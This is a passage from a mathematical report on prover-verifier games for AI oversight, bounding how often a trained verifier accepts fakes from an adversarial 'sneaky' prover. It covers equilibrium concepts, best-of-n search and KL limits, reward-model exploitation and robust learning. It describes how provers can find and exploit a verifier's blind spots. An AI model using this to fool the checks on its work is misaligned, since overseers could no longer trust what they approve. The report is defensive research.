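Suppose the trained verifier in the 100-problem example accepts fakes on eight problems, but the sneaky prover finds only three of them. The observed errors are 0.07 and 0.03, which sum to F = 0.10, so the verifier looks optimal. Adding d = 0.05 gives the true total of 0.15. If the sneaky prover had found no fakes, the observed total would have been 0.07, which is below F and therefore impossible against best responses. An observed total below F thus indicates a weak attack and implies that d is at least F − 2L_obs.

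If provers sometimes break their roles, the bound needs two more terms: the share of problems on which the helpful prover is wrong and the share on which the sneaky prover is right. These can be large, since Kim and Lee put the accuracy of Kirchner and colleagues' prover at about 60%, which would add 0.4 to the bound. A designer who has a correct solution from another source can use it on those problems in place of the prover's, because the rejection rate of any correct solution is an upper bound on the completeness error.

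The main difficulty is that d is usually unknown. It compares the sneaky prover with the best attack among all possible incorrect solutions, and a search can miss that attack. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025), a paper on image classification, notes that exhaustive search for an optimal adversary is infeasible with high-dimensional data. Kirchner and colleagues also concede that they have no simple way to test a verifier against every sneaky prover in the model family.

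A stronger attack can at least show that d is not zero. On the plus-sign puzzle, Anil and colleagues froze the verifier and trained the prover further against it, and every yes-answer was still correct. They then optimized the messages directly, without a prover network, and the share of correct yes-answers fell to 99%. So the trained prover had missed some fakes, and both attacks may have missed others.

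Kirchner and colleagues' training suggests how large d can be. In some of their runs, each round of prover training ends when the sneaky prover's incorrect solutions score as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. If the scores were acceptance probabilities, the observed errors would then sum to about 1, no better than if the verifier ignored the proofs. This comparison is rough because the scores are unbounded. The same verifier could have had a low loss on the earlier provers' solutions it was trained on. The next round's verifier learns from the new attacks, but judging the final verifier's d requires a new attack on that verifier.

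A published theorem handles weak adversaries differently. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (2022) studies a classifier, Arthur, that sees only a feature of the input chosen by a helpful prover, Merlin, or an adversarial one, Morgana. The theorem bounds Merlin's precision, meaning how reliably the features he picks determine the class:

$$\text{precision} \;\ge\; u-\frac{r}{u+r/B}, \qquad \text{with } u = 1-\epsilon_c \text{ and } r = \frac{\kappa\,\epsilon_s}{\alpha}$$

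Here ε_c and ε_s are the error rates against the actual players, each taken for the worse of the two classes, and B measures class imbalance. κ is large when Merlin could score well using features equally common in both classes. α measures Morgana's strength as her success rate relative to Merlin's at finding convincing features where they exist. With κ = B = 1 and both errors at 0.05, the guaranteed precision is 0.90 if α = 1, but only about 0.60 if α = 0.1.

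This theorem requires only that Morgana not be much worse than Merlin, whereas a small d means she must be nearly as good as the best possible attacker. The weaker requirement is more plausible when one model plays both roles. But the guarantee covers only the features that this particular Merlin selects and does not bound the success of a stronger attacker.

### The bound for cross-entropy loss

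The absolute loss gives a clean theorem but is awkward to train with. If a network produces its score through a logistic function, the slope of the absolute loss is score × (1 − score), which vanishes when the verifier is confidently wrong as well as when it is confidently right. Anil and colleagues chose the logarithmic loss because its gradient vanishes only when the answer is right. With cross-entropy and best-responding provers, the verifier's loss is

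$$L(v) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[-\ln a(x) - \ln(1-b(x))\big]$$

where a(x) and b(x) are again the highest scores of a correct and an incorrect solution. Now turn the scores into decisions by accepting every solution that scores at least 1/2. If the verifier rejects every correct solution of a problem, a(x) is below 1/2 and −ln a(x) is more than ln 2. If it accepts an incorrect one, b(x) is at least 1/2 and −ln(1 − b(x)) is at least ln 2. Each error therefore costs at least ln 2 before the halving, so the error rates at threshold 1/2 satisfy (derived here)

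$$e_c + e_s \;\le\; \frac{2L}{\ln 2}$$

If the verifier instead uses its scores as acceptance probabilities, the bound is 2L, because 1 − a ≤ −ln a and b ≤ −ln(1 − b). A verifier within ε of the lowest cross-entropy loss L\* has L ≤ L\* + ε, so either bound still holds with L\* + ε in place of L.

In the 100-problem example, the lowest loss is 0.1 ln 2, or about 0.069, which comes from giving the indistinguishable proofs of the ten twinned problems a score of 1/2. The threshold bound is 0.2, twice the floor of 0.1 that the thresholded verifier reaches, because both proofs of a twinned problem incur a loss of ln 2 but the thresholded verifier gets only one of them wrong.

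The bound becomes much looser if the class cannot express doubt about particular problems. Suppose V contains only the version that accepts the twinned proofs, a verifier that accepts everything, and one that rejects everything. The best commitment now rejects everything with probability 1/11 to avoid an infinite loss. Its loss is about 0.168, so the threshold bound is 0.48, although the thresholded verifier still has a total error of 0.10. If the same scores are used as acceptance probabilities, e_c and e_s are 0.09 each, for a total of 0.18.

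Thresholding a mixture gives a weighted majority vote, which may not belong to V and can even have an error below the floor. If three verifiers each accept fakes on a different third of the problems and make no other mistakes, a random draw among them has a soundness error of 1/3, but a majority vote has none. The majority vote requires running all three verifiers on every proof.

Learning theorists have studied how well cross-entropy can substitute for the error rate. *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions* (2023) proves bounds on how far a classifier's error rate can exceed the lowest in a restricted class, such as a family of neural networks, given how far its cross-entropy exceeds the lowest in that class. The bounds also depend on a "minimizability gap", which *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) defines as the lowest loss that a single member of the class can reach over all inputs,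 minus the average of the lowest losses reachable on each input separately.

The earlier example with verifiers A and B, each perfect on one problem and fooled on the other, has a large gap of this kind. The errors can be zero on each problem separately, but no mixture gets their sum below 0.5. With such a gap, getting close to the lowest cross-entropy does not guarantee getting close to the lowest error rate. These theorems also assume that examples come from a fixed distribution, but provers choose their solutions in response to the verifier.

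Kirchner and colleagues trained with a third loss, which compares pairs of solutions and rewards the verifier for scoring the correct one higher. By the same reasoning as above, a low comparison loss means that the best fake rarely outranks the best correct solution of the same problem, but it does not bound e_c + e_s. For example, if a correct solution and a fake score 3 and 2 on one problem but 1 and 0 on another, the verifier ranks both pairs correctly, yet no single threshold accepts both correct solutions and rejects both fakes. Kirchner and colleagues note that adding a constant to all the scores for one problem leaves the comparison unchanged, and they add a penalty that keeps scores near zero. In preliminary experiments, this loss and cross-entropy gave similar training dynamics.

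### Why an approximate Nash equilibrium promises nothing

The bound F + 2ε applies to a verifier whose commitment is close to the best one, taking into account how the provers will respond. The guarantee is lost entirely in an approximate Nash equilibrium, because each player's strategy is only close to the best one against what the others are currently doing.

In the stalemate in the game of Anil and colleagues, the prover always sends the same message, and the verifier answers yes with probability 1/2 whatever it receives. If half of the true answers are yes and the verifier cannot solve the problems alone, neither player can gain by changing its own strategy. This is an exact Nash equilibrium, so ε = 0, and F = 0 because Anil and colleagues assume a perfect verifier. Both errors are 1/2, so they sum to 1. A bound that depends only on F and ε therefore cannot be useful for Nash equilibria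 if it has to allow this case.

In the language-model game, the verifier reads solutions and could learn to recognize the ones the provers currently submit. A stalemate is still possible, as an example derived here shows. Suppose every problem has a detailed correct proof and two indistinguishable terse proofs, one correct and one incorrect. V contains a perfect verifier that accepts only the detailed proof. In the stalemate, the provers submit the terse proofs and the verifier gives every solution a score of 1/2.

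- The provers gain nothing by switching, because every proof gets the same score.
- The verifier has to give both terse proofs the same score s, so its absolute loss is ½(1 − s) + ½s = ½ whatever it does.

This is also an exact Nash equilibrium whose errors sum to 1, although F = 0. If the verifier leads, it can commit to accepting only detailed proofs. The helpful prover then writes them, and both errors fall to zero.

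Anil and colleagues search for Nash equilibria partly because they prove that every verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium. A designer can therefore find a Nash equilibrium and then check whether it is a Stackelberg one. Their proof relies on the perfect verifier, and the result can fail without it (derived here). Suppose every problem has a correct proof that verifiers A and B both accept, and two fake proofs, one accepted only by A and the other only by B. The best commitment is to play each verifier half the time, which gives e_s = F = 1/2. The sneaky prover then does equally well with either fake, so it may submit the one A accepts on every problem. If it does, the verifier would gain by switching to B, so the outcome is a Stackelberg equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium.

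The choice of equilibrium concept remains an open question for oversight more generally. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, includes the questions of how robust alignment proposals are to different equilibrium concepts and which concepts suit interactions between AI systems.

### Local optima and gradient training

To use the bound F + 2ε, a designer needs to know ε, the distance to the best commitment in the class. Gradient training can at most reach a local optimum, which may be far from the best commitment.

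Here is an example, derived here, in which training gets stuck even though the provers always respond perfectly. Every problem has two correct proofs in different formats. Verifier A accepts only the first format, and it also accepts a fake on 20% of problems. Verifier B accepts only the second format and is never fooled, so F = 0. If the verifier plays B with a small probability t, the helpful prover keeps using the first format, and

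$$e_c + e_s = t + 0.2\,(1-t) = 0.2 + 0.8\,t$$

Every small step towards B raises the total, which reaches 0.6 at t = 1/2 before it starts to fall. Training that starts at A therefore stays there, with ε = 0.1. If A accepted fakes on 90% of problems, it would still be a local optimum, with ε = 0.45, so we can't infer anything about ε from the fact that training has stopped improving.

Even a local solution can be hard to find. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (2020) considers games in which one player minimizes a function and the other maximizes it. It proves that finding a point where gradient training nearly stops moving is PPAD-complete. Problems in the class PPAD always have a solution, but no efficient general method for finding one is known. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (2026) proves that the problem is also hard when neither player's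 choice restricts the other's options, which the 2020 proof left open. This case is closer to an oversight game, since the verifier's parameters do not restrict the prover's. Both are worst-case results for games of pure conflict, so they do not show that checkability training, where the helpful prover and the verifier cooperate, is hard on ordinary problems.

Hammond and Adam-Day describe a training method that accounts for the verifier's role as leader. The verifier changes much more slowly than the prover, and its update includes a correction for how the prover will react. With high probability, the method converges to the neighbourhood of a local Stackelberg equilibrium if it starts near enough. The correction requires inverting a matrix with one row for each prover parameter, which is intractable for a large model, and a substitute that needs less compute can fail to converge. Hammond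 and Adam-Day did not use these methods in their experiments.

The language-model experiments train in rounds instead. Kirchner and colleagues restart the verifier each round and train it on solutions from the original prover and those of earlier rounds, weighting past rounds equally. Kim and Lee give each round twice the weight of the one before. Restarting may help the verifier escape a bad local optimum. But in both cases the verifier minimizes its loss on a fixed set of solutions, which doesn't include the provers' response to its new strategy, so a low training loss does not bound ε or d.

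### Worst-case guarantees in *Neural Interactive Proofs*

Hammond and Adam-Day's main theorem concerns worst-case errors instead of averages. In their game, *nip*, a prover and a verifier exchange messages, and the verifier then decides whether an input belongs to a given set. The verifier's highest error probability is c over inputs in the set and s over inputs outside it. The verifier's loss is c + s and the prover's is c − s, so they cooperate on inputs in the set and compete on the rest.

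Their Theorem 8 states that if there is a valid proof system whose worst-case errors sum to less than 1, then a pair of strategies is valid if and only if it is an approximate verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium.

The approximation allowed here is very loose. The prover's tolerance is 1 minus the lowest loss of any valid system, so if that loss is 0.1, the prover may fall short of its best response by up to 0.9. The verifier's tolerance allows any loss up to 1. The theorem therefore guarantees validity but not small errors, since a system whose errors sum to 0.99 is also valid.

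The proof also has a gap in the direction showing that every valid system is an approximate equilibrium. Hammond and Adam-Day check that the prover cannot gain more than its tolerance, but not the verifier's condition. Their definition evaluates the verifier's loss against the worst prover within the tolerance, so the claim can fail (derived here). Suppose a perfect system exists, which makes the prover's tolerance 1. Take another system with c = s = 0.3, which is valid.

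1. The prover's best response has a loss of 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.
2. A prover that sends useless messages on inputs in the set, but keeps its best attack on the others, has a loss of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, which is within the tolerance.
3. Against that prover the verifier's loss is 1.3, above the limit of 1, so this valid system is not an approximate equilibrium.

Equilibrium does imply validity, and this direction matters more for oversight. At such an equilibrium, the verifier's loss stays below 1 against every prover within the tolerance. One such prover copies the actual prover on inputs in the set and uses the best attack on the rest. Validity requires exactly that the verifier's loss against this prover be below 1.

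For small errors, the argument behind F + 2ε carries over more directly. If the prover responds perfectly and the verifier is within ε of its best commitment, the worst-case errors sum to at most their own floor plus ε (derived here). That floor can be much higher than F. On a twinned problem, the verifier accepts the best fake at least as often as the best correct proof, so a single twinned problem raises the floor to at least 1. In the 100-problem example, the average errors can sum to 0.10, but the worst-case errors sum to at least 1. No valid system exists for such a task, and Theorem 8 does not apply.

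Hammond and Adam-Day also ask when ordinary training on average loss is enough to control the worst case. Their Proposition 9 gives two conditions. First, for every strategy, the worst loss in a large sample must be close to the true worst loss. Second, on that sample, the strategy with the lowest average loss must have a worst loss within some margin ρ of the best possible. Then, with enough data, the trained strategy's worst-case loss will, with high probability, exceed the lowest achievable by at most ρ plus a small amount.

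Hammond and Adam-Day show that the first condition holds if, among other things, the loss changes only gradually between similar inputs. Code and mathematics rarely behave this way. In the paper's own code-checking dataset, the median bug was an edit of only seven characters. For the second condition they give a formula for ρ, which implies that ρ is at least the trained strategy's worst-case loss minus its average loss (derived here). A verifier with an average loss of 0.05 that fails completely on some input therefore has ρ ≥ 0.95, so almost nothing is guaranteed. They present the result as a way to "gesture at" helpful conditions and acknowledge that these do not always hold.

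Their alternative, Proposition 10, adds an adversary that picks the inputs on which the system does worst. The approximate equilibria of this three-player game match those of the original game. The adversary must be able to produce any input, know whether it belongs to the set, and find the worst cases exactly. An adversary that misses some failures makes the verifier look safer than it is, just as a weak sneaky prover does.

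## What agnostic learning guarantees about a learned verifier

The bound F + 2ε depends on how close a trained verifier comes to the best one in its class. Learning theory bounds the number of examples a learner needs to come that close, even when the class contains no perfect verifier. These sample bounds, like the cross-entropy bounds, assume examples from a fixed distribution, so what counts as an example matters a great deal in a game where the prover reacts to the verifier.

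### Learning without assuming a perfect verifier

In PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, the standard model of learning theory, a learner sees random labelled examples. In the realizable case, where some rule in the class makes no errors, the learner must, with probability at least 1 − δ, return a rule whose error is at most ε. Agnostic learning requires only that the error be at most ε above that of the best rule in the class. If the best verifier in V errs on 8% of examples and ε is 0.05, an agnostic learner may return one that errs on 13%.

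The obvious method is to return the verifier with the fewest mistakes on the training examples. Suppose first that V is finite and contains a perfect verifier. A verifier with an error of at least ε judges m independent examples correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). The probability that any such verifier survives training is therefore at most |V|e^(−εm), which is no more than δ once

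$$m \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\Big(\ln|V| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\Big)$$

Without a perfect verifier, a single mistake no longer rules a verifier out, and the learner has to compare error rates. Hoeffding's inequality limits how misleading the observed rates can be. It states that the average of m independent values between 0 and 1 differs from its expectation by t or more with probability at most 2e^(−2mt²). The proof then takes three steps:

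1. Set t = ε/2. For one fixed verifier, the training error and the true error differ by ε/2 or more with probability at most 2e^(−mε²/2).
2. The probability that this happens to any verifier in V is at most 2|V|e^(−mε²/2). This is no more than δ once m ≥ (2/ε²) ln(2|V|/δ).
3. With that many examples, the chosen verifier's true error is at most ε/2 above its training error. Its training error is no higher than the best verifier's, which in turn is at most ε/2 above that verifier's true error. The chosen verifier is therefore within ε of the best.

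For a class of a million verifiers, with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, about 370 examples suffice in the realizable case and about 15,300 in the agnostic case. These numbers grow with the logarithm of the class size, so a class a thousand times larger adds only about 140 examples in the realizable case and 5,500 in the agnostic case.

Infinite classes, such as neural networks with adjustable weights, need a different measure of size. The usual one is the VC dimension, written D here, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, give a learner whose error exceeds the best error in the class, L\*, by an amount of order

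$$\sqrt{\frac{L^*\,(D+\ln(1/\delta))}{m}} \;+\; \frac{D+\ln(1/\delta)}{m}$$

No learner can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor. The number of examples grows as 1/ε if L\* is zero and as 1/ε² if L\* is large, so a nearly realizable class needs nearly as few examples as a realizable one. The constant in the theorem is in the hundreds of millions, so the theorem shows how fast the number of examples grows but doesn't give a usable estimate of that number.

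Their learner may also return a rule outside the class, and part of its advantage depends on this. *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning* (Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy, 2024) proves that every learner restricted to the class falls short of the optimum by a factor of √ln(1/L\*), which is only about 2 at L\* = 0.01.

### Simple verifiers: traces from a fixed distribution

Balcan, Blum, Li and Sharma apply these ideas to step-by-step reasoning in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Their verifiers take a reasoning trace, which is a problem followed by a sequence of steps, and check whether each step follows from what came before. A "simple" verifier is right about a trace if it accepts every step of a correct trace or rejects a faulty one at exactly the first wrong step.

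The training traces and the traces the verifier later judges come from the same fixed distribution. Theorem C.2 covers the agnostic case with the Hoeffding argument above and needs the same number of examples, up to a constant factor. For infinite classes, the VC dimension times the logarithm of the maximum trace length replaces ln|V|, because the verifier must judge every prefix of a trace.

Balcan and colleagues stress that the guarantee fails once a reasoner uses the verifier's feedback. If the verifier rejects the seventh step, the reasoner will replace it and try again, perhaps many times, until a trace passes. The new traces don't come from the original distribution, so the theorem no longer applies to them.

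*Verify to Amplify*, by most of the same researchers, takes up this problem. Its verifier receives an arbitrary sequence of traces, which may depend on its earlier verdicts, and the theorems bound its total number of mistakes. These bounds assume realizability but no distribution over the traces.

The paper also compares two ways of collecting training data for a verifier. One records a reasoner working with an expert verifier, and the other lets the learned verifier interact with the reasoner and corrects the verifier's mistakes. In the paper's example, one wrongly rejected step leads the reasoner towards traces with a hidden error that almost never appears in the recorded data. With equal amounts of data, learning from recordings instead of interaction can raise the rate of soundness errors by a factor proportional to the VC dimension. This supports retraining a verifier on provers that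 have already reacted to it, as Kirchner and colleagues do between rounds.

### Trustable verifiers: every proof of a random problem

For a "trustable" verifier, each example is a whole problem instead of a single trace. The verifier errs on a problem if it rejects any of the problem's correct proofs or accepts any incorrect one. Problems still come from a fixed distribution, but the proofs can come from anywhere, including a prover that has studied the verifier. This matches the game, which takes the worst case over proofs for each problem and then averages over problems.

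By Theorem C.4, a learner can come within ε of the lowest such error in a finite class using a number of examples of the same order as before. For a class of a million verifiers, it would again need about 15,300 examples, but each example is now a problem with a complete set of correct proofs.

The proof works because the learner can determine exactly whether a verifier errs on a training problem. A "gold-standard reasoner" supplies all the correct proofs of the problem, at most k, and the learner arranges them as a tree with the problem at the root. Every faulty trace leaves the tree at some step, and a verifier that accepts the trace must accept that step. So the learner only has to test each possible one-step departure from the tree. If proofs have T steps and there are |Σ| possible steps, this takes at most about kT|Σ| tests per problem. Each verifier then has an error of 0 or 1 on each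 problem, and Hoeffding's inequality applies as before.

Both requirements are demanding. If the gold-standard reasoner misses a valid proof, that proof counts as faulty under the theorem. The set of possible steps must also be finite and small enough to test in practice, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and steps of 20 tokens give about 10⁹⁴ possible next steps. If a designer instead used a trained sneaky prover to search for accepted fakes, the measured error would again be too low by an unknown gap like d.

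Balcan and colleagues observe that if each problem has one correct proof, a verifier that rejects every wrong step can be used to find that proof. One tries possible first steps until the verifier accepts one, then does the same for each later step. If a proof has at most T steps, each from a set Σ, this takes at most T|Σ| tries. When Σ is small enough to try every option, such a verifier could therefore solve the problems without a prover, which a weak verifier in an oversight game presumably can't. Checking can stay much easier than solving if the verifier only has to reject faulty proofs once they are complete. For example, it is easy to check whether given values satisfy a logical formula, but finding such values is believed to be intractable in general.

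### What the single error rate hides

Theorem C.4 combines both kinds of mistake into one error rate, q. The completeness error and the soundness error are each at most q, so their sum is at most 2q (derived here). But a verifier with q = 0.10 could make only one kind of mistake, either rejecting some correct proof on 10% of problems or accepting a fake on 10% of them.

The rate q can also be high when the game's errors are zero. Suppose every problem has two correct proofs, and a verifier accepts one of them and rejects the other, along with all fakes. Then q = 1 because the verifier rejects a correct proof for every problem. But e_s = 0 because it rejects all fakes, and e_c = 0 because a helpful prover can learn to write the proof it accepts. Instead of this verifier, a learner that minimizes q could choose one that a sneaky prover can fool.

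The same proof works for the game's own errors (derived here). Each problem contributes 1 − a(x) to e_c and b(x) to e_s. Both contributions lie between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to each error. About 15,800 problems are enough to estimate e_c and e_s to within 0.025 for all million verifiers at once, with probability 0.99.

The verifier with the lowest estimated sum then has a true sum at most 0.10 above that of the best single verifier. If no mixture beats that best verifier, this is the bound F + 2ε with ε = 0.05. The designer can also use the two estimates to choose how to divide the error between completeness and soundness. The learner needs only a modest number of problems, but it needs the exact values of a(x) and b(x), so it must find the most convincing correct and incorrect proofs for every verifier it compares.

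### Why a low average error says little about the game

Most test sets measure the error on a random sample of proofs, which is easier to measure than soundness error. Since soundness error depends only on the most convincing fake, average error can rank two verifiers in the wrong order (derived here). Suppose each problem has 1,000 incorrect proofs, all equally likely to appear in the test data, and both verifiers accept all correct proofs. The "leaky" verifier accepts one of the 1,000 incorrect proofs on every problem. The "patchy" verifier accepts all 1,000 on 5% of problems and none on the rest. On random incorrect proofs, the leaky verifier has an error of 0.1% and the patchy one 5%. In the game, their soundness errors are 100% and 5%. An agnostic learner that trains on random proofs will tend to choose the leaky verifier, and more data makes that choice more likely.

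Average error gives only a weak general bound on e_s. If every incorrect proof of a problem has a probability of at least r of being sampled, then e_s is at most the average error on incorrect proofs divided by r (derived here), because the most convincing incorrect proof has a weight of at least r in that average. In the example, r is 1/1,000, so the leaky verifier's 0.1% average error gives a bound of 1, which is its actual soundness error. For proofs in ordinary language, r is so small that the bound is useless. More data doesn't help much, because the average error of the best verifier in the class is also divided by r.

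### A prover that submits the best of n attempts

A prover with limited means of searching for fakes is less dangerous than the best possible one. The simplest case is best-of-n selection, in which a fixed base prover writes n independent proofs and submits the one with the highest verifier score. Let η be the probability that a single proof from the base prover is a verifier mistake, meaning an incorrect proof that the verifier accepts. The submitted proof is one of the n attempts, so it can be a mistake only if at least one of them is. Therefore (derived here)

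$$\Pr[\text{the submitted proof is a mistake}] \;\le\; n\,\eta$$

The bound holds for any way of choosing among the n proofs, and η can be an average over problems. With η = 0.0001, the bound is 1% at n = 100. At n = 10,000 it reaches 100% and no longer guarantees anything.

In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) derive the exact distribution of the response that best-of-n selects, assuming that no two responses have the same score. If a random response scores no higher than z with probability G and strictly lower than z with probability G⁻, then best-of-n selects z with probability Gⁿ − (G⁻)ⁿ. This is at most n(G − G⁻), which is n times the original probability of z. The increase is close to n-fold when z is rare and has the highest score, which is the case for a very convincing fake.

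The number of attempts determines which of the two verifiers above is safer. The table assumes that the base prover draws uniformly from the 1,000 incorrect proofs and, if it finds one that the verifier accepts, submits it.

| Attempts n | Leaky verifier accepts a fake | Patchy verifier accepts a fake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 5% |
| 52 | 5.1% | 5% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 5% |

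Average error ranks the verifiers correctly against a prover that makes up to 51 attempts and wrongly against a more persistent one.

Measuring a small η also takes a lot of data. If a fixed verifier makes no mistakes on m random proofs from the base prover, a tester can be 99% confident that η is below about 4.6/m. Showing that η ≤ 0.0001 therefore takes about 46,000 proofs. Keeping the bound at 1% against a prover that makes 10,000 attempts requires η ≤ 0.000001, which takes about 4.6 million proofs to show (derived here).

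Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study a similar problem for a reward model, which scores a language model's responses. In best-of-n selection, the base model generates n responses and the one with the highest score is chosen. They measure the reward model's mean squared error on the base model's responses. As n grows, the n responses are more likely to include a good one, but part of the possible loss in true quality grows as the square root of the product of n and that mean squared error. They construct cases in which this loss occurs. In their experiments on grade-school math problems, accuracy first rose with n and then fell.

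Huang and colleagues also propose a selection method whose guarantee doesn't weaken as n grows, because it limits how far the selected responses can depart from what the base model would usually write. A designer can use it to choose among a prover's proofs, but it doesn't protect against a prover that makes its own selection before submitting.

### Limits on how far training moves the prover

Reinforcement learning changes the prover itself, so there is no number n to count. Developers often limit the change through the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained prover π and the base prover π₀:

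$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) \;=\; \sum_z \pi(z)\,\ln\frac{\pi(z)}{\pi_0(z)}$$

This report uses standard inequalities to derive a bound on mistakes when this quantity is at most K. Let p be the probability that the trained prover's proof is a verifier mistake.

1. Sorting proofs into mistakes and non-mistakes cannot increase the divergence, so p ln(p/η) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − η)) ≤ K.
2. The sum p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) is never below −ln 2, and −(1 − p) ln(1 − η) is never negative.
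3. It follows that p ln(1/η) ≤ K + ln 2, and therefore

$$p \;\le\; \frac{K+\ln 2}{\ln(1/\eta)}$$

Comparing this with the n-fold bound requires the KL divergence that best-of-n selection produces. Beirami and colleagues proved that this divergence is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, a formula that earlier papers had treated as exact. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, extended the result to more general settings and to other measures of change. For each measure, the next table shows a bound, derived here, on how often a prover could exploit a mistake if it is limited to the amount of change that best-of-100 can produce, with η = 0.0001.

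| Measure of change | Limit for best-of-100 | Bound on p |
|---|---|---|
| Largest factor by which any proof becomes more likely | 100 | 1% |
| Chi-squared divergence | 49.3 | 7.0% |
| KL divergence | 3.6 | 47% |
| Total variation distance | 0.945 | 94.5% |

The chi-squared bound is η + √(η · chi-squared), where chi-squared divergence is the average squared relative change in a proof's probability. The total variation bound is η + total variation, where total variation distance is the largest change in the probability of any set of proofs.

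The KL bound is weak because KL divergence averages the logarithm of each proof's increase in probability, so even a very large increase for a few rare proofs adds little to it. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) estimates that raising a rare event's probability from q to α takes a KL divergence of about α ln(α/q). Raising mistakes from 0.01% to 10% of proofs requires a divergence of only about 0.6. Best-of-4 selection can produce that much divergence, but it can raise mistakes only to 0.04%.

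Kwa and colleagues show that the problem is worse when rewards have no upper limit. If very large reward errors are not rare enough, a model can get arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence and no improvement in true quality. Limiting scores to between 0 and 1 rules this out, because a fake that appears one time in a thousand can add at most 0.001 to the average score. Kirchner and colleagues used unbounded scores, which lack this protection.

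A KL limit is more useful against a single, very unlikely exploit. Kwa and colleagues used gradient-guided search to find a high-reward text that the base model would write with a probability of about e^(−1340). Best-of-n sampling would never find it. By the bound above, a model with a KL divergence of at most 10 would produce that text less than 1% of the time. But η includes all the verifier's mistakes, some of which may be far more common.

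### Adversarially robust learning

The game's worst case over proofs also appears in research on adversarial examples, such as images altered slightly to fool a classifier. Adversarially robust learning assigns each example x a set U(x) of versions that an adversary may substitute for it. The robust error of a classifier v is the probability that the adversary can find a version it gets wrong:

$$R(v) \;=\; \Pr_{(x,y)}\big[\text{some } z\in U(x) \text{ has } v(z)\neq y\big]$$

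If x is a problem, U(x) is the set of its incorrect proofs and the right label y is "reject", then the robust error of a verifier that answers yes or no is exactly its soundness error (derived here). Completeness error corresponds less closely to robust error, because robust learning requires the right answer on every version of an input, while e_c requires the verifier to accept at least one correct proof. A designer can bound e_c from above by choosing one reference proof for each problem and adding it as a separate example with the label "accept".

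For infinite classes, robust learning can fail where ordinary learning succeeds. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) proved in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* that a class can have a VC dimension of 1 and still not be robustly learnable by any learner that must return a member of the class, however many examples the learner sees. Choosing the verifier with the lowest worst-case loss on the training problems can therefore fail.

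A simplified version of their construction, derived here, shows how. Suppose only 200 of 300 possible problems ever occur. For every set of 100 problems, V contains a verifier that accepts one fake on each of those problems and is otherwise perfect. No other verifier accepts the same fakes. The verifier that accepts fakes only on the 100 problems that never occur has no soundness error in practice.

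After seeing 100 of the problems that occur, a learner can rule out every verifier with a weak spot among them. It has no information about which of the remaining 200 problems will occur, so whichever verifier it picks has, on average, 50 weak spots among the problems that occur, which gives an expected soundness error of 25%. For any number of training problems, a larger version of the example gives the same expected error.

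Combining verifiers solves this. A majority vote of any three rejects every fake, as in the earlier example. In the game, the designer can also draw one of 100 such verifiers at random after the prover has submitted its proof, and a fake then passes with probability at most 1%.

Learners that may return a majority vote of several classifiers can succeed in general. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) trains many classifiers on random resamples of the data, each with the lowest worst-case loss on its resample, and takes a majority vote. Each classifier may be fooled by some versions of an example, but for most examples no single version fools many of the classifiers. In the realizable case, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the VC dimension, whereas the earlier bound could grow exponentially with it.

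The number of classifiers can still be large. Montasser proves that, even with unlimited data, some classes with VC dimension D require 2^(D+1) − 1 separate training runs, which is 2,047 for D = 10.

*Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) achieves the best possible rate in the agnostic case. Its learner also combines classifiers trained on random parts of the data, and it uses held-out examples to decide how many votes a positive answer needs. With on the order of (D + ln(1/δ))/ε² examples, it comes within ε of the lowest robust error in the class. Ordinary agnostic learning has the same rate, so up to constant factors, guarding against the worst proof of each problem takes no more examples than doing well on random proofs.

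Every voter in the learned vote treats indistinguishable proofs identically, so the bound e_c + e_s ≥ h still applies (derived here). Both 2026 results also assume that the learner knows U(x) and can find the classifier with the lowest worst-case loss on any set of training examples. For a verifier, this means the learner must know which proofs are incorrect and find the most convincing of them.

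Adversarial training, which trains a model on the attacks found against it, only approximates that step. Montasser points to evidence that it overfits severely, with low worst-case loss on the training examples but high worst-case loss on new ones. A verifier trained this way may therefore resist every attack on its training problems and still be easy to fool on new problems.

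## Keeping soundness by giving up completeness

The two errors must sum to at least F, but a designer can try to push the whole total onto one side. A designer who fears accepting fakes more than losing correct proofs would require e_s = 0 and tolerate whatever completeness error results. A verifier that rejects everything always meets this requirement, so what matters is how small the completeness error can be. In the example with 100 problems, the smallest possible completeness error is 0.10, because the verifier has to reject every proof of the ten twinned problems.

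### The price of zero soundness error

C₀ denotes the lowest completeness error of any verifier in V, or any mixture of them, that has no soundness error. Randomizing cannot lower C₀ (derived here). If a mixture never accepts a fake, neither does any verifier in it, and the mixture's completeness error is at least the average of theirs. So some single sound verifier does at least as well as the mixture.

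C₀ is always at least F, and it can be much larger. Suppose V contains a verifier that rejects everything and another that errs only by accepting a fake on one problem in a million. Then F is 0.000001, but C₀ is 1.

Combining verifiers can recover some of the lost completeness. Suppose one sound verifier accepts only algebra proofs and another accepts only geometry proofs. A rule that accepts a proof if either verifier accepts it is also sound, and it covers both subjects. But this rule becomes unsound if even one of the verifiers is unsound. A rule that accepts a proof only if all the verifiers accept it is sound as long as at least one of them is.

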